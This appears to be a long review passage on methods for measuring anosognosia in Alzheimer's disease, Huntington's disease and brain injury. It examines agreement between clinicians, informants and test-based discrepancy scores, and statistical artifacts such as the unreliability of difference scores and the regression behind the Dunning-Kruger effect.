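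In 1998, Agnew and Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model, which distinguishes three possible faults. As Cosentino and colleagues summarise it, patients with executive anosognosia never recognise a memory error as abnormal. Those with mnemonic anosognosia recognise it but do not add it to their knowledge of themselves. In primary anosognosia, the error does not reach conscious awareness. Asking for an estimate after the test can help identify the mnemonic form. With this form, the woman would say four after today's test but predict eight again tomorrow. The estimate would not separate the executive form from the primary one, because in both cases she would probably still say eight after the test.

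Ansell and Bucks looked for the mnemonic pattern by giving Alzheimer's patients a word list three times. Cosentino and colleagues report that the patients overestimated their recall every time, but their predictions fell from one round to the next, and afterwards they knew that they had done worse than predicted. After a delay, some of this awareness had faded, but their estimates did not fully return to their starting level. Because the patients retained part of what they had learned, the result only partly fits the mnemonic account.

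A patient's estimate immediately after the test mostly reflects what she noticed, while an estimate half an hour later also reflects what she remembers. If she says four straight away and seven later, she has forgotten the failure, but an examiner who asked only the later question might conclude that she never noticed it.

Low mood can make patients look more aware of their deficits than they are. Ye, Seidler and colleagues (2026), in *Executive anosognosia in progressive supranuclear palsy versus Parkinson’s disease*, studied people with two brain diseases that can impair planning and flexible thinking. The number of these problems that patients reported in daily life correlated at about 0.65 with their depressive symptoms and at about 0.00 with their test performance. Mood does not always have this effect, since Cleret de Langavant and colleagues found similar memory ratings in patients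 with and without depression.

Both of those studies used general questionnaires, but depression could affect a prediction too. A depressed woman who predicts three words and recalls three may know her limits, or she may expect to do badly at everything. The examiner could tell which by adding a test she can still pass. If she knows her limits, she should expect to pass it.

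## Several methods applied to the same patients

If interviews, questionnaires and predictions all measure the same lack of awareness, a patient who appears unaware on one should usually appear unaware on the others. Several research groups have tested this by using two or more methods with the same patients.

### Three methods in Alzheimer's disease

In 2007, Hannesdottir and Morris assessed 92 people with Alzheimer's disease using a clinician's rating, a patient-informant discrepancy and a performance discrepancy (the difference between a patient's estimated and actual test scores). According to *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues, 2018), the clinicians' ratings correlated with the patient-informant discrepancies, but neither correlated with the performance discrepancies. The performance discrepancies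 were instead related to patients' memory and executive function (the ability to plan and to control one's attention).

Hannesdottir and Morris concluded that the methods detect two kinds of unawareness. In primary anosognosia, the disease damages a lasting system for self-awareness, and clinicians and informants notice the effects. In secondary anosognosia, poor memory or executive function prevents the patient from judging her performance at the time, which raises her performance discrepancy.

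*Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Leicht, Berwig and Gertz, 2010) found the same pattern in 32 patients. Clinical ratings and questionnaire discrepancies correlated closely, but discrepancies on four neuropsychological tests were unrelated to either. *Fehlende Krankheitseinsicht bei Alzheimer-Demenz und methodische Aspekte ihrer Erfassung* (Leicht, 2011) concludes that the three methods measure partly different aspects of self-assessment.

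Tondelli and colleagues compared methods in 27 people, 12 with Alzheimer's disease and 15 with milder memory impairment. For the clinician's rating, they used the Clinical Insight Rating Scale (CIRS). The examiner talks to the patient and the caregiver separately, then rates the patient's awareness of four things: the reason for the visit, their cognitive problems, their difficulties with everyday activities, and whether their condition is getting worse. Each item scores 0 for full insight, 1 for partial insight and 2 for none, and a total of 2 or more counts as anosognosia. A man who knows why he has come and admits that his memory is poor, but only partly admits his trouble with money and denies that his condition is getting worse, would score 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

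The informant measure was the 30-item AQ-D. For the performance discrepancies, patients took five tests and then rated how well they had done on each, from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The researchers used published norms to convert each test result to the same scale, then subtracted the converted result from the patient's rating.

The CIRS and the AQ-D correlated at 0.61. Most of their correlations with the performance discrepancies were weaker.

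| Performance discrepancy | Correlation with CIRS | Correlation with AQ-D |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed recall of a word list | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Recall of a story | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Recall of a complex figure | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Frontal Assessment Battery (short executive tasks) | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Stroop test (naming ink colours while ignoring the words) | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Because they tested many correlations, Tondelli and colleagues required a p-value below 0.003. In a sample of 27, a correlation must be about 0.55 to meet that threshold, and only the correlations of 0.61 and 0.59 did. The methods with lower correlations may still be related, since the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.35 in so small a sample runs from about −0.03 to 0.64. The sample also contained few patients with severe unawareness, and correlations tend to be lower when most people's scores are close together.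 The average AQ-D score was 2.1, and the group with milder impairment averaged −3.0, meaning that they reported more problems than their caregivers did.

The correlation of 0.59 between AQ-D scores and the performance discrepancy may have little to do with awareness. Patients who did worse on the Frontal Assessment Battery had higher AQ-D scores (a correlation of −0.75), and the performance discrepancy is calculated partly from that test result. The published figures imply that the 0.59 falls to about −0.06 if the test result is held constant.

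### Experts, informants and tests in Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that affects movement, thinking and behaviour. Van der Zwaan, Roos and de Bot (2025), in *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease*, compared methods in 117 early-stage carriers of the gene variant. All were working or had worked within the previous two years, and 84 did not yet have the motor signs needed for a clinical diagnosis.

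A physician and a neuropsychologist independently judged whether each participant clearly failed to recognise evident symptoms and their effect on daily life. They answered yes or no, choosing no when in doubt. For the informant discrepancy, participants and a partner or close relative filled in the same questionnaire about apathy, disinhibition and executive problems. For the performance discrepancy, the researchers compared participants' own answers about executive problems with their results on a set of cognitive tests. Participants did not predict their test scores, so this measure is closer to a general self-rating than to the predictions that memory researchers collect.

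| Method | Classed as unaware |
|---|---|
| Physician | 13 of 104 rated |
| Neuropsychologist | 17 of 112 rated |
| Either expert | 24 |
| Informant discrepancy | 5 |
| Performance discrepancy | 6 |
| Any of these | 30 of 117 |

The experts and the two discrepancy scores gave 35 classifications of unawareness (24 + 5 + 6), covering 30 different people. So at most five people were classified as unaware by more than one method, and at least 25 by only one.

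The cut-offs explain some of this. Van der Zwaan and colleagues classed a discrepancy as anosognosia if it was at least 1.96 standard deviations from the sample's own average. In a normal distribution, about 2.5% of people lie that far out in a given direction, or about three in 117, however many are really unaware. If every participant had overrated themselves by the same amount, the method would have classed nobody as unaware. The informant discrepancy identified only five people, so it could not have confirmed more than five of the experts' 24 cases.

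The cut-offs can't explain why the 30 people classed as unaware reported more behavioural problems on the questionnaire than the other participants did (an average total of 103, against 75). They even rated themselves worse than their informants rated them (94). Van der Zwaan and colleagues call this a paradox. It might arise because the experts considered different symptoms from those on the questionnaire. People with Huntington's disease can fail to notice their own involuntary movements while knowing that they have become apathetic, and the questionnaire covers apathy but not movements.

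### Agreement beyond chance

The two experts, at least, were answering the same question. They agreed that six people were unaware and that 79 were not. The results below for 103 people assume that both experts rated everyone whom either classed as unaware.

| | Neuropsychologist: unaware | Neuropsychologist: not unaware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician: unaware** | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| **Physician: not unaware** | 11 | 79 | 90 |
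| **Total** | 17 | 86 | 103 |

The experts agreed about 85 of the 103 people (83%), but two people who both rarely say "unaware" will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. If a physician picked 13 people at random and a neuropsychologist picked 17, they would on average both pick 13 × 17 / 103 = 2.1 of the same people and both pass over 90 × 86 / 103 = 75.1, so they would agree about roughly 77 people.

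Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. Here it is (85 − 77.3) / (103 − 77.3) = 0.30. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

The kappa of 0.30 is approximate because 13 physician ratings and five neuropsychologist ratings were missing. At least 99 participants must have had both ratings, so at most four of the 18 apparent disagreements could be people whom only one expert rated. Removing four would raise kappa to 0.38 or 0.39. Sampling error is a larger source of uncertainty, because with so few positive cases the 95% confidence interval around 0.30 extends from about 0 to 0.6.

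van der Zwaan and colleagues suggest that the experts disagreed because they spent different amounts of time with participants and discussed different topics. The experts had a shared definition but no fixed list of questions. Examiners who use the CIRS, which specifies what to rate, agree much better, with the correlation of 0.91 mentioned earlier. The researchers also suspect that experts sometimes mistake avoidance, a deliberate refusal to think about the illness, for anosognosia. Their data offer little support for this, since scores on a questionnaire about avoidance correlated at only 0.04 with the combined classification.

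### An interview and a questionnaire after brain injury

Agreement between methods can be considerably better. In *Concordance between the Awareness Questionnaire and Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview*, Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2019) studied 80 people who lived in the community and had suffered a moderate or severe brain injury an average of 3.6 years earlier.

Fleming, Strong and Ashton published the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview (SADI) in 1996. An examiner spends 20 to 30 minutes asking open questions about what has changed since the injury, how the changes affect daily life and what the person hopes to do in future. The examiner then scores the person's knowledge of the deficits, understanding of their consequences and ability to set realistic goals, each from 0 (no impairment of awareness) to 3 (severe impairment), giving a total from 0 to 9. A woman who knows that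 her memory is poor and that she can no longer manage her accounts, but plans to return to work as an accountant next month, would score low on the first two parts and high on the third.

The Awareness Questionnaire takes 5 to 10 minutes. The injured person and a relative each compare the person's present abilities with those before the injury, rating 17 items from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The score is the self-rating minus the relative's rating.

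The two measures correlated at 0.65. Ownsworth and colleagues looked for cut-offs at which the measures classified people most consistently. The table shows two pairs of cut-offs alongside the experts' ratings in Huntington's disease, with kappa calculated from the published counts.

| Comparison | Both unaware | Only one unaware | Neither unaware | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and neuropsychologist | 6 | 18 | 79 | 83% | 0.30 |
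| SADI of 3 or more, questionnaire of 4 or more | 29 | 16 | 35 | 80% | 0.60 |
| SADI of 5 or more, questionnaire of 12 or more | 9 | 13 | 58 | 84% | 0.50 |

The percentages of agreement are nearly equal, but the kappas differ. In the second row, each measure classed almost half the people as unaware, so chance alone would produce only 50% agreement. Stricter cut-offs raise agreement to 84% but lower kappa, because most of the added agreement comes from people neither measure classed as unaware.

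The kappa of 0.60 probably overstates the agreement somewhat. The researchers chose the cut-offs to suit these 80 people, and the cut-off of 4 is far below the 20 points that the questionnaire's developers proposed for hospital inpatients. The two measures also share a source of information. The examiners scored the interview without using the questionnaire, but they had a checklist of changes since the injury, usually filled in by a family member. A relative who exaggerated would therefore raise both scores, as with the short and full versions of the AQ-D.

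Bogod, Mateer and Macdonald (2003), in *Self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, compared the same interview with a different questionnaire, the Dysexecutive Questionnaire, which covers problems with planning, impulses and social behaviour, and found a significant but marginal relationship. The interview was more closely related than the questionnaire to tests of frontal lobe function, and it also predicted how severe the injury had been. Two comparisons of an interview with a self-other questionnaire, both in people with brain injuries, can therefore give quite different impressions of how well such measures agree.

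### Three explanations of low agreement

The methods may measure different kinds of awareness, as Hannesdottir and Morris argued. A patient could have a realistic general opinion of her memory and still fail to notice that she has just forgotten seven words. If this explanation is right, measures of the same kind should agree well, and measures of different kinds should predict different things. For example, a patient-informant discrepancy might predict whether a patient will refuse help at home, while a performance discrepancy might predict whether she corrects her own mistakes.

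The results of Tondelli and colleagues do not fit the first of these expectations. The ten correlations among their five performance discrepancies average only 0.24, lower than the average correlation of those discrepancies with the AQ-D (0.36) or the CIRS (0.30). The discrepancies on the two verbal memory tests correlated at just 0.25, and those on the two executive tests at −0.05, so the low average is hard to explain by saying that awareness is specific to each ability and that a patient can judge her memory well and her attention badly. The sample is small, but these correlations give no evidence that the five scores measure one separate kind of awareness.

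Another possibility is that the methods compare the same self-report with different reference standards. If so, measures should agree when they share an informant and disagree when they don't. The pattern in the Alzheimer's studies is consistent with this. The CIRS examiner interviews the caregiver before scoring the patient, and the same caregiver fills in half of the AQ-D. The performance discrepancies don't involve the caregiver. The CIRS and AQ-D may therefore agree because both depend on what the same caregiver believes.

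Cleret de Langavant and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Huntington's disease, comparing the same self-ratings with both a memory test and informants' ratings. In 19 early-stage patients with an informant, patients' ratings of their own memory correlated at 0.65 with free recall on the test, and informants' ratings correlated at 0.48. Informants also tended to rate memory as worse when the patient's everyday functioning had declined. An early-stage patient who judged her memory correctly could therefore look unaware if her husband had seen her give up driving and assumed that her memory had declined too. With only 19 pairs, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, but the relation between informants' ratings and everyday functioning appeared at both stages of the disease.

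Researchers could easily test this explanation by having one clinician score the CIRS after talking only to the patient and looking at her test results, while another scores it in the usual way. If the first clinician's scores correlated much less with the AQ-D than the second's, much of the reported correlation of 0.61 would be due to both scales relying on the same caregiver.

Finally, the measures may be noisy. Two measures of the same thing will correlate weakly if each contains a lot of random error. The experts' kappa of 0.30 suggests noise, since they were judging the same people by the same definition, and so do the weak correlations between similar tests. If noise is the cause, averaging several scores should improve agreement, because random errors partly cancel. A rough calculation from the correlations that Tondelli and colleagues published suggests that averaging patients' ranks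 on the five performance discrepancies would produce a score that correlates with the AQ-D at about 0.58, almost as strongly as the CIRS does. Without the Frontal Assessment Battery, the figure is about 0.45, still higher than the correlation for any of the other four tests alone. This favours noise over two unrelated kinds of awareness as the explanation, although part of the improvement could arise because patients with more advanced disease score worse on everything.

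Noise is a less plausible explanation for measures that give stable results, such as the Patient Competency Rating Scale, on which repeated ratings correlated at 0.85 or more in the studies described earlier. But the difference between two stable ratings can be unstable, so those correlations do not establish that discrepancy scores are stable.

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to use every method at least twice with the same patients, with two informants for each patient and several tests of each ability. Suppose performance discrepancies correlated at 0.9 between the first and second measurements, and informant discrepancies did too, but the two kinds of discrepancy correlated at only 0.3 with each other. Noise could not explain that low correlation. If the informant discrepancy also changed greatly when a different relative answered, the reference standard would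 probably be the cause. If it did not, there would be much stronger evidence that the methods measure different kinds of awareness. Tondelli and colleagues, van der Zwaan and colleagues, and Ownsworth and colleagues each used their methods only once, so their data can't distinguish the explanations in this way.

### Overlapping brain correlates

Tondelli and colleagues used brain scans to test whether the methods measure different things. If they do, the researchers reasoned, each should be related to shrinkage in different parts of the brain. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this. Those that used performance discrepancies had mostly linked unawareness to frontal regions, while those that used informants had more often linked it to regions further back. But some of the older studies had examined only frontal regions.

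The researchers divided each scan into small cubes (voxels) and tested whether patients with higher scores had less grey matter in each one. They did this separately for the CIRS, the AQ-D and the five performance discrepancies, adjusting for age and scores on a brief cognitive test. They report that all seven measures were related to shrinkage of the right hippocampus, and take this as support for a single mechanism in which failing memory prevents patients from updating what they know about themselves.

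The evidence for the overlap is thin. Only the results for the AQ-D and the Frontal Assessment Battery discrepancy remained significant after correction for the very large number of voxels tested. The region common to all seven measures consists of six voxels. For the Stroop test, the published list of affected regions includes the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus but not the hippocampus. All seven maps also come from the same 27 brains, so they are not independent confirmations. If a few patients had both a small hippocampus and high scores, they would have influenced every map.

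Even a solid overlap would not show that the methods measure the same thing. As Alzheimer's disease advances, the hippocampus shrinks and many other things get worse. A patient with a small hippocampus will probably recall few words, which raises her performance discrepancy unless she lowers her self-rating to match. She will also have more trouble at home, so her caregiver will have more to report on the AQ-D. Both scores would then be related to hippocampal volume even if one reflected poor monitoring of her test performance and the other an outdated opinion of herself. The brief cognitive test measures severity too crudely to rule this out. Tondelli and colleagues call any mechanistic interpretation of their results speculative.

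### Rates and individual diagnoses

As with paralysis, the reported rate of anosognosia depends heavily on the method. Among the 117 people with the Huntington's gene variant, it was 4% by informant discrepancy, 5% by performance discrepancy and 26% by any method. Van der Zwaan and colleagues counted anyone who was unaware by at least one method, which includes people whom a single method would miss but also includes every method's false positives. Requiring two methods to agree would have left at most five cases.

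Disagreement between methods affects comparisons between groups less. Cacciamani and colleagues combined 18 articles in a meta-analysis and treated all measures of awareness as comparable, regardless of method. People with mild Alzheimer's disease scored 1.39 standard deviations lower in awareness than healthy people. This difference can be real even if the methods often disagree about individuals, because each may give people with dementia lower awareness scores on average. But the methods may not identify the same patients within the dementia group, which matters when a clinician is deciding whom to warn about driving or managing money.

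## What subtraction does to a score

Subtraction can make a discrepancy score less reliable than the two scores it is calculated from. It can also make patients with severe deficits look less aware than patients with mild ones, even if both groups know equally little about themselves.

### The reliability of a difference

Suppose patients and informants rate the same abilities, and each set of ratings has a reliability of 0.90. In test theory, this means 90% of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between patients and 10% from error. Subtracting one rating from the other removes what they share, but not the errors, because the patient and the informant make them independently. The difference therefore contains the errors of both ratings but only part of the real variation.

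If both ratings vary equally from patient to patient, and *r* is the correlation between them, the formula is:

reliability of the difference = (mean of the two reliabilities − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With a correlation of 0.60, the reliability of the discrepancy scores is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. With a correlation of 0.80 it is only 0.50, so half of their variation is error. In a statistics exercise from ShareStats, people take an assertiveness test before and after training. The two sets of scores have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80 and correlate at 0.65, and the reliability of the change is 0.355.

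The correlation between patients' and informants' ratings depends on who is in the sample. If every patient is fully aware, the two ratings agree closely and the discrepancy scores are mostly error. If some patients know about their deficits and others don't, the correlation is lower and the scores are more reliable. In the Huntington's study by Cleret de Langavant and colleagues, patients' and informants' ratings of memory correlated at 0.4 across 33 pairs. If each rating had a reliability of 0.90, the difference between them would have a reliability of 0.83.

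*Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, by Williams and Zimmerman, argues that difference scores are better than their reputation. When the two totals are equally reliable, their difference is least reliable if they also vary equally. Suppose informants' totals have a standard deviation of 20 and patients' totals only 10, with reliabilities of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80 as before. The reliability of the difference is then 0.72 instead of 0.50. Converting both totals to z-scores (standard deviations from the mean) before subtracting removes this advantage, because it makes them vary equally. The paper also notes that some errors are shared. If a patient and her husband fill in the questionnaire after an unusually bad week, both may report too many problems, and subtraction cancels the shared error.

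But a discrepancy score can be reliable without being a good measure of awareness. In the example with unequal variation, it correlates at 0.89 with the informant's total, so it mostly measures how impaired the informant thinks the patient is. It also correlates at 0.45 with the patient's own total, so patients who admitted to more problems would, on average, count as less aware.

### The built-in correlation with performance

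Because researchers subtract a patient's test result from her self-rating, a low result pushes her performance discrepancy up. To see how strongly, give the self-ratings and the results a variance of 1 each and call the correlation between them *r*. The covariance of the difference with the result is *r* − 1, and the variance of the difference is 2 − 2*r*. Dividing *r* − 1 by the square root of 2 − 2*r* gives the correlation between the discrepancy and the result:

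correlation = −√((1 − *r*) / 2)

When self-ratings and test results have the same standard deviation but are unrelated, the discrepancy score (self-rating minus result) correlates with the result at −0.71. A researcher who shuffled the self-ratings among the patients at random would get about the same figure. If self-ratings and results correlate at 0.50, the figure is −0.50, and it approaches zero only as their correlation approaches 1. The negative correlation is stronger when self-ratings vary less than results. If self-ratings have half the standard deviation of the results and are unrelated to them, it is −0.89.

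Tondelli and colleagues, who compared several methods in 27 patients, published the correlation between each performance discrepancy and the result of the same test.

| Test | Correlation with the discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Recall of a complex figure | −0.51 |
| Delayed recall of a word list | −0.62 |
| Recall of a story | −0.66 |
| Frontal Assessment Battery | −0.82 |
| Stroop test, number of errors | +0.73 |
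| Stroop test, time taken | +0.10 |

The correlation with Stroop errors is positive because more errors mean worse performance. The researchers probably calculated the Stroop discrepancy from errors, not time, which would explain why time hardly matters.

Tondelli and colleagues correctly write that patients with higher discrepancies performed worse, but this is not evidence that worse performers know less about themselves, since ratings unrelated to the results would produce correlations of about this size. The correlation of −0.82 would be expected if the ratings were unrelated to the results and had a standard deviation 70% as large.

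The weaker correlations are not evidence of good awareness either. A figure of −0.51 could come from patients whose self-ratings correlate at 0.48 with their results, or from patients whose self-ratings are unrelated to their results but vary 1.7 times as much. A reader needs the correlation between self-ratings and results to distinguish these cases, but the published table omits it.

The same problem affects comparisons between stages of a disease. Cleret de Langavant and colleagues found that patients at the early and later stages of Huntington's disease rated their memory about equally, at −12 and −16 on a scale from −80 to +80, but their average free-recall scores differed greatly, at 29 and 20. They converted the ratings and test results to z-scores and subtracted. The average index was −0.45 at the early stage, which they read as preserved awareness, and 0.54 at the later stage, which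 they read as unawareness.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the memory tests. The researchers considered the possibility that patients at both stages knew their memory was worse but could not tell by how much. They used the index to rule this out, but it cannot, because patients who all gave the same vague answer would also have a higher index once their memory declined. The index correlated with every memory score, at −0.36 to −0.65, while the difference between patients' and informants' ratings correlated with none of them.

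Standardising also causes a problem if the researchers calculated the z-scores within their own sample, because the average patient then has an index of zero, however aware or unaware the patients are as a group. The values −0.45 and 0.54 are consistent with this, since they cancel almost exactly when weighted by group size.

### Regression to the mean and the Dunning-Kruger debate

Psychologists have argued about the same subtraction in healthy people since *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar. On a 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter of the class scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning explained this pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, as a dual burden. People need much the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it, so those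 who lack it make mistakes and also fail to recognise them.

The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The last row of the table shows the errors they would have made if everyone had given the class's average estimate of 13.3.

| | Bottom quarter (11 students) | Top quarter (13 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Estimated score | 14.2 | 14.0 |
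| Error | +4.6 | −2.9 |
| Error if everyone had said 13.3 | +3.7 | −3.6 |

The weakest and strongest students gave almost the same estimate. Across the class, self-assessments correlated with actual scores at only 0.05 to 0.19. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people far from average on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that regression made some overestimation at the bottom almost inevitable. They also noted that people near the bottom of a scale have little room to underestimate themselves. But they argued that regression alone would have produced equally large errors at the top, where the errors were smaller.

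Critics answered that people's general tendency to rate themselves above average would explain the asymmetry. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) describes a simulation in which researchers gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-ratings, and the pattern still appeared. The bottom quarter of any class has an average rank near the 12th percentile, but if its members rated themselves at random, they would on average place themselves at the 50th. If everybody was also 12 points too optimistic, they would place themselves at the 62nd, as the bottom quarter of Kruger and Dunning's students did. The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) concludes from random data that the effect has nothing to do with psychology.

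That conclusion goes too far. The fictional people have no idea how well they did, and a real person who failed the test and was equally ignorant would be unaware of failing. The simulation shows that the pattern can appear even if poor performers have no less insight than good ones. In patients, then, a large discrepancy can reflect real ignorance of a deficit, but a discrepancy that grows as a disease advances does not show that awareness is declining.

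#### Errors in the test and errors in the estimate

Some of the regression comes from luck in the test. Suppose a woman usually recalls five words from a list and predicts five, but recalls only three today because a noise distracted her. Her discrepancy is two words, although her opinion of her memory is accurate. A group of patients selected for low scores will contain more people who had bad luck than good luck.

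In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, tried to remove this effect. They asked 124 students to estimate their marks straight after a psychology exam, and used a second exam five weeks later to measure the marks' reliability. The raw marks on the two exams correlated at 0.50. They divided the slope of the line relating estimates to marks by this reliability, which made the line steeper. The average overestimate in the bottom quarter fell only from 8.4 to 7.2 marks out of 40, while the average underestimate in the top quarter fell from 1.7 to 0.2.

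Luck in the exam therefore explains little of the overestimation among the weakest students. Weak and strong students gave similar estimates, so the original slope was only about 0.2, and doubling it still leaves it far from 1. The correction does not, however, account for vagueness in the estimates themselves.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also describe experiments by Burson, Larrick and Klayman, who varied how hard a task seemed. On easy tasks, nearly everyone claimed to have done well compared with others, so poor performers looked overconfident. On hard tasks, nearly everyone claimed to have done badly, so poor performers looked accurate and good performers underestimated themselves. Ehrlinger and colleagues reply that Kruger and Dunning's tests were hard, with average scores between 49% and 66%, yet poor performers still overestimated themselves.

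#### Separate questions for skill and for self-assessment

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured skill with one set of questions and the error in self-assessment with another, so bad luck on one set could not affect both measures. They gave 151 current and former university students 48 visual puzzles to measure skill. The students then solved 90 more, rating their confidence after each one, and estimated their overall score and their rank among other students.

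Less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more. Skill correlated with the error at −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. Participants' estimates correlated only moderately with their results (0.43 and 0.47), so the error depended mainly on the result that the researchers subtracted.

The confidence ratings help test the dual burden. Less skilled participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But they were also less confident than the others, and McIntosh and colleagues found no sign that they made worse use of the information they had. In a statistical model that separated the possible influences, differences in actual performance accounted for the whole effect, and differences in the confidence measures slightly reduced it.

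This is good evidence against the idea that poor performers overestimate themselves because they have unusually little insight, but weaker evidence about why estimates are so vague. Performance is part of the error by definition, so it will have a large role in a model of the error whenever people's estimates do not follow their results, whatever the reason. The participants were also healthy students, so the study cannot rule out the possibility that brain disease directly damages the ability to notice mistakes.

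Another way to avoid the artifact is to test whether estimates are more scattered among people with less ability. Gignac and Zajenkowski did this with intelligence in 2020 and found equally large errors at every level. Hiller argues in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) that this finding probably resulted from how they recoded the self-ratings, so it does not settle the question.

#### Floor and ceiling effects

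The ends of a scale can produce a similar pattern. On Tondelli and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4, a patient with a result of 0 can have a discrepancy from 0 to +4, while one with a result of 4 can have a discrepancy from −4 to 0. Even patients who answer at random will therefore seem to overestimate themselves if they perform badly and underestimate themselves if they perform well.

*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) argues that such limits explain the whole effect. Halfway through a statistics exam, 665 students in Moscow predicted their marks out of 100, and earned a bonus mark if they came within three. In the simplest model, a prediction is the student's actual mark plus a random error, cut off at 0 and 100. A student who scores 95 can therefore guess at most 5 marks too high, but up to 95 too low.

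The limits must have some effect, but probably not enough. In that model, the random errors have a standard deviation of 12.5 marks, so a student with a mark of 10 would predict only 11.5 on average. Magnus and Peresetsky made the limits more flexible and obtained a curve very close to the students' average predictions, but only with a standard deviation of 29.6, more than twice the 13.0 found for the actual differences between predictions and marks.

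### Alternatives to a difference score

The simplest alternative is to keep self-ratings and results as separate variables. Researchers can then plot one against the other and check whether patients' ratings rise with their results as steeply as healthy people's do. The plot also shows whether a group's ratings are too high throughout or unrelated to the results, a distinction that is lost in a single difference score.

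Verfaillie, Timmers and colleagues (2019), in *Amyloid-β Load Is Related to Worries*, show why the separate results are worth publishing. They studied 106 people who had gone to a memory clinic with complaints but had normal test results. Deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, were related to an index of awareness (coefficient 0.55, in a model that let the relation vary with education). Neither part of the index was significantly related to amyloid by itself (−0.10 for complaints and −0.16 for recall of stories).

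Verfaillie and colleagues interpret a high index as heightened awareness, but their published formula subtracts tested memory from self-rated memory, so a high value should mean that people overrate their memory. Either the formula or the interpretation seems to be reversed. The separate coefficients are weak, but they suggest that people with more amyloid have slightly fewer complaints and slightly worse recall, which looks more like reduced awareness.

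Keeping the variables separate still leaves problems. Measurement error in a test flattens the line relating self-ratings to test results, so patients can appear to have less insight only because the test is less reliable for them. And if nearly all patients in an early stage do well on an easy test, their self-ratings cannot correlate strongly with their results, however good their insight.

#### Residuals

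Clinicians usually want one number for each patient. A residual is one such number: the patient's self-rating minus the average self-rating of people who got the same result. Suppose healthy adults are asked to predict how many of ten words they will recall, and their predictions average 4 + 0.5 × words recalled. Those who recall three words would then have predicted 5.5 on average. A patient who predicts eight and recalls three has a discrepancy of 5 words but a residual of 2.5, because half of her error is typical of healthy adults with that score.

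Each choice of comparison group has a drawback. If researchers fit the line to the patients, the residuals have no correlation with performance, but the average patient at each level of performance counts as normally aware. If severe memory loss destroys awareness, the residuals will not show it. Fitting the line to healthy people avoids that problem, but few healthy people recall only three words, so researchers must extend the line beyond most of their data. Bad luck on the test still affects the residual.

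#### Condition-based regression analysis

Researchers often want to know whether unawareness has consequences, such as accidents at home. Suppose accidents depend only on how bad patients' memory is and correlate at −0.50 with their test results, while their self-ratings are unrelated to both. The discrepancy score would still correlate at 0.35 with accidents, because it includes the test result with its sign reversed. A researcher might conclude that unaware patients have more accidents, although patients' beliefs about their memory made no difference.

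Condition-based regression analysis guards against this mistake by predicting accidents from the self-rating and the test result together. The researcher concludes that overestimation matters only if two conditions hold:

- Among patients with the same test result, those with higher self-ratings have more accidents.
- Among patients with the same self-rating, those with lower test results have more accidents.

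In the example only the second condition holds, so the method would correctly reject the conclusion.

Studies need larger samples to meet both conditions, because each effect has to be clear by itself. Measurement error also remains a problem. If the test is unreliable, the model controls for memory incompletely, and effects of memory that the test missed can be wrongly attributed to the self-rating. The method also gives no score for an individual patient, so it can't replace a discrepancy score in a clinic.

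### How much disagreement noise could explain

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by random error. His formula, which Personality Project reproduces, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If two measures with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.80 correlate at 0.40, their correlation without random error would be 0.40 / √(0.50 × 0.80) = 0.63.

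The correction shows roughly how much noise contributed to the low agreement in Tondelli and colleagues' study. The five performance discrepancies had an average correlation of 0.36 with the AQ-D, the patient-informant questionnaire, and 0.30 with the CIRS, the clinician's rating. The correlation of 0.91 between examiners can serve as the reliability of the CIRS, although it is probably too high because it ignores day-to-day changes. For the AQ-D, a plausible assumption is 0.80, which is the result of the formula for differences if the patient's and caregiver's totals each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.50.

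The reliability of a single performance discrepancy is much less certain. If all five discrepancies measure the same awareness equally well, the average correlation between them, 0.24, estimates the reliability of each. But if a patient can be aware of one difficulty and unaware of another, the scores could be reliable and still correlate weakly. The table shows what three possible reliabilities would imply.

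| Assumed reliability of one performance discrepancy | Corrected correlation with AQ-D | Corrected correlation with CIRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

With the lowest value, noise explains most of the disagreement with the AQ-D. Two measures of the same thing could then correlate at most 0.44, and the observed 0.36 is not far below that. With the highest value, noise leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, so the methods would have to differ in what they measure or in their reference standard.

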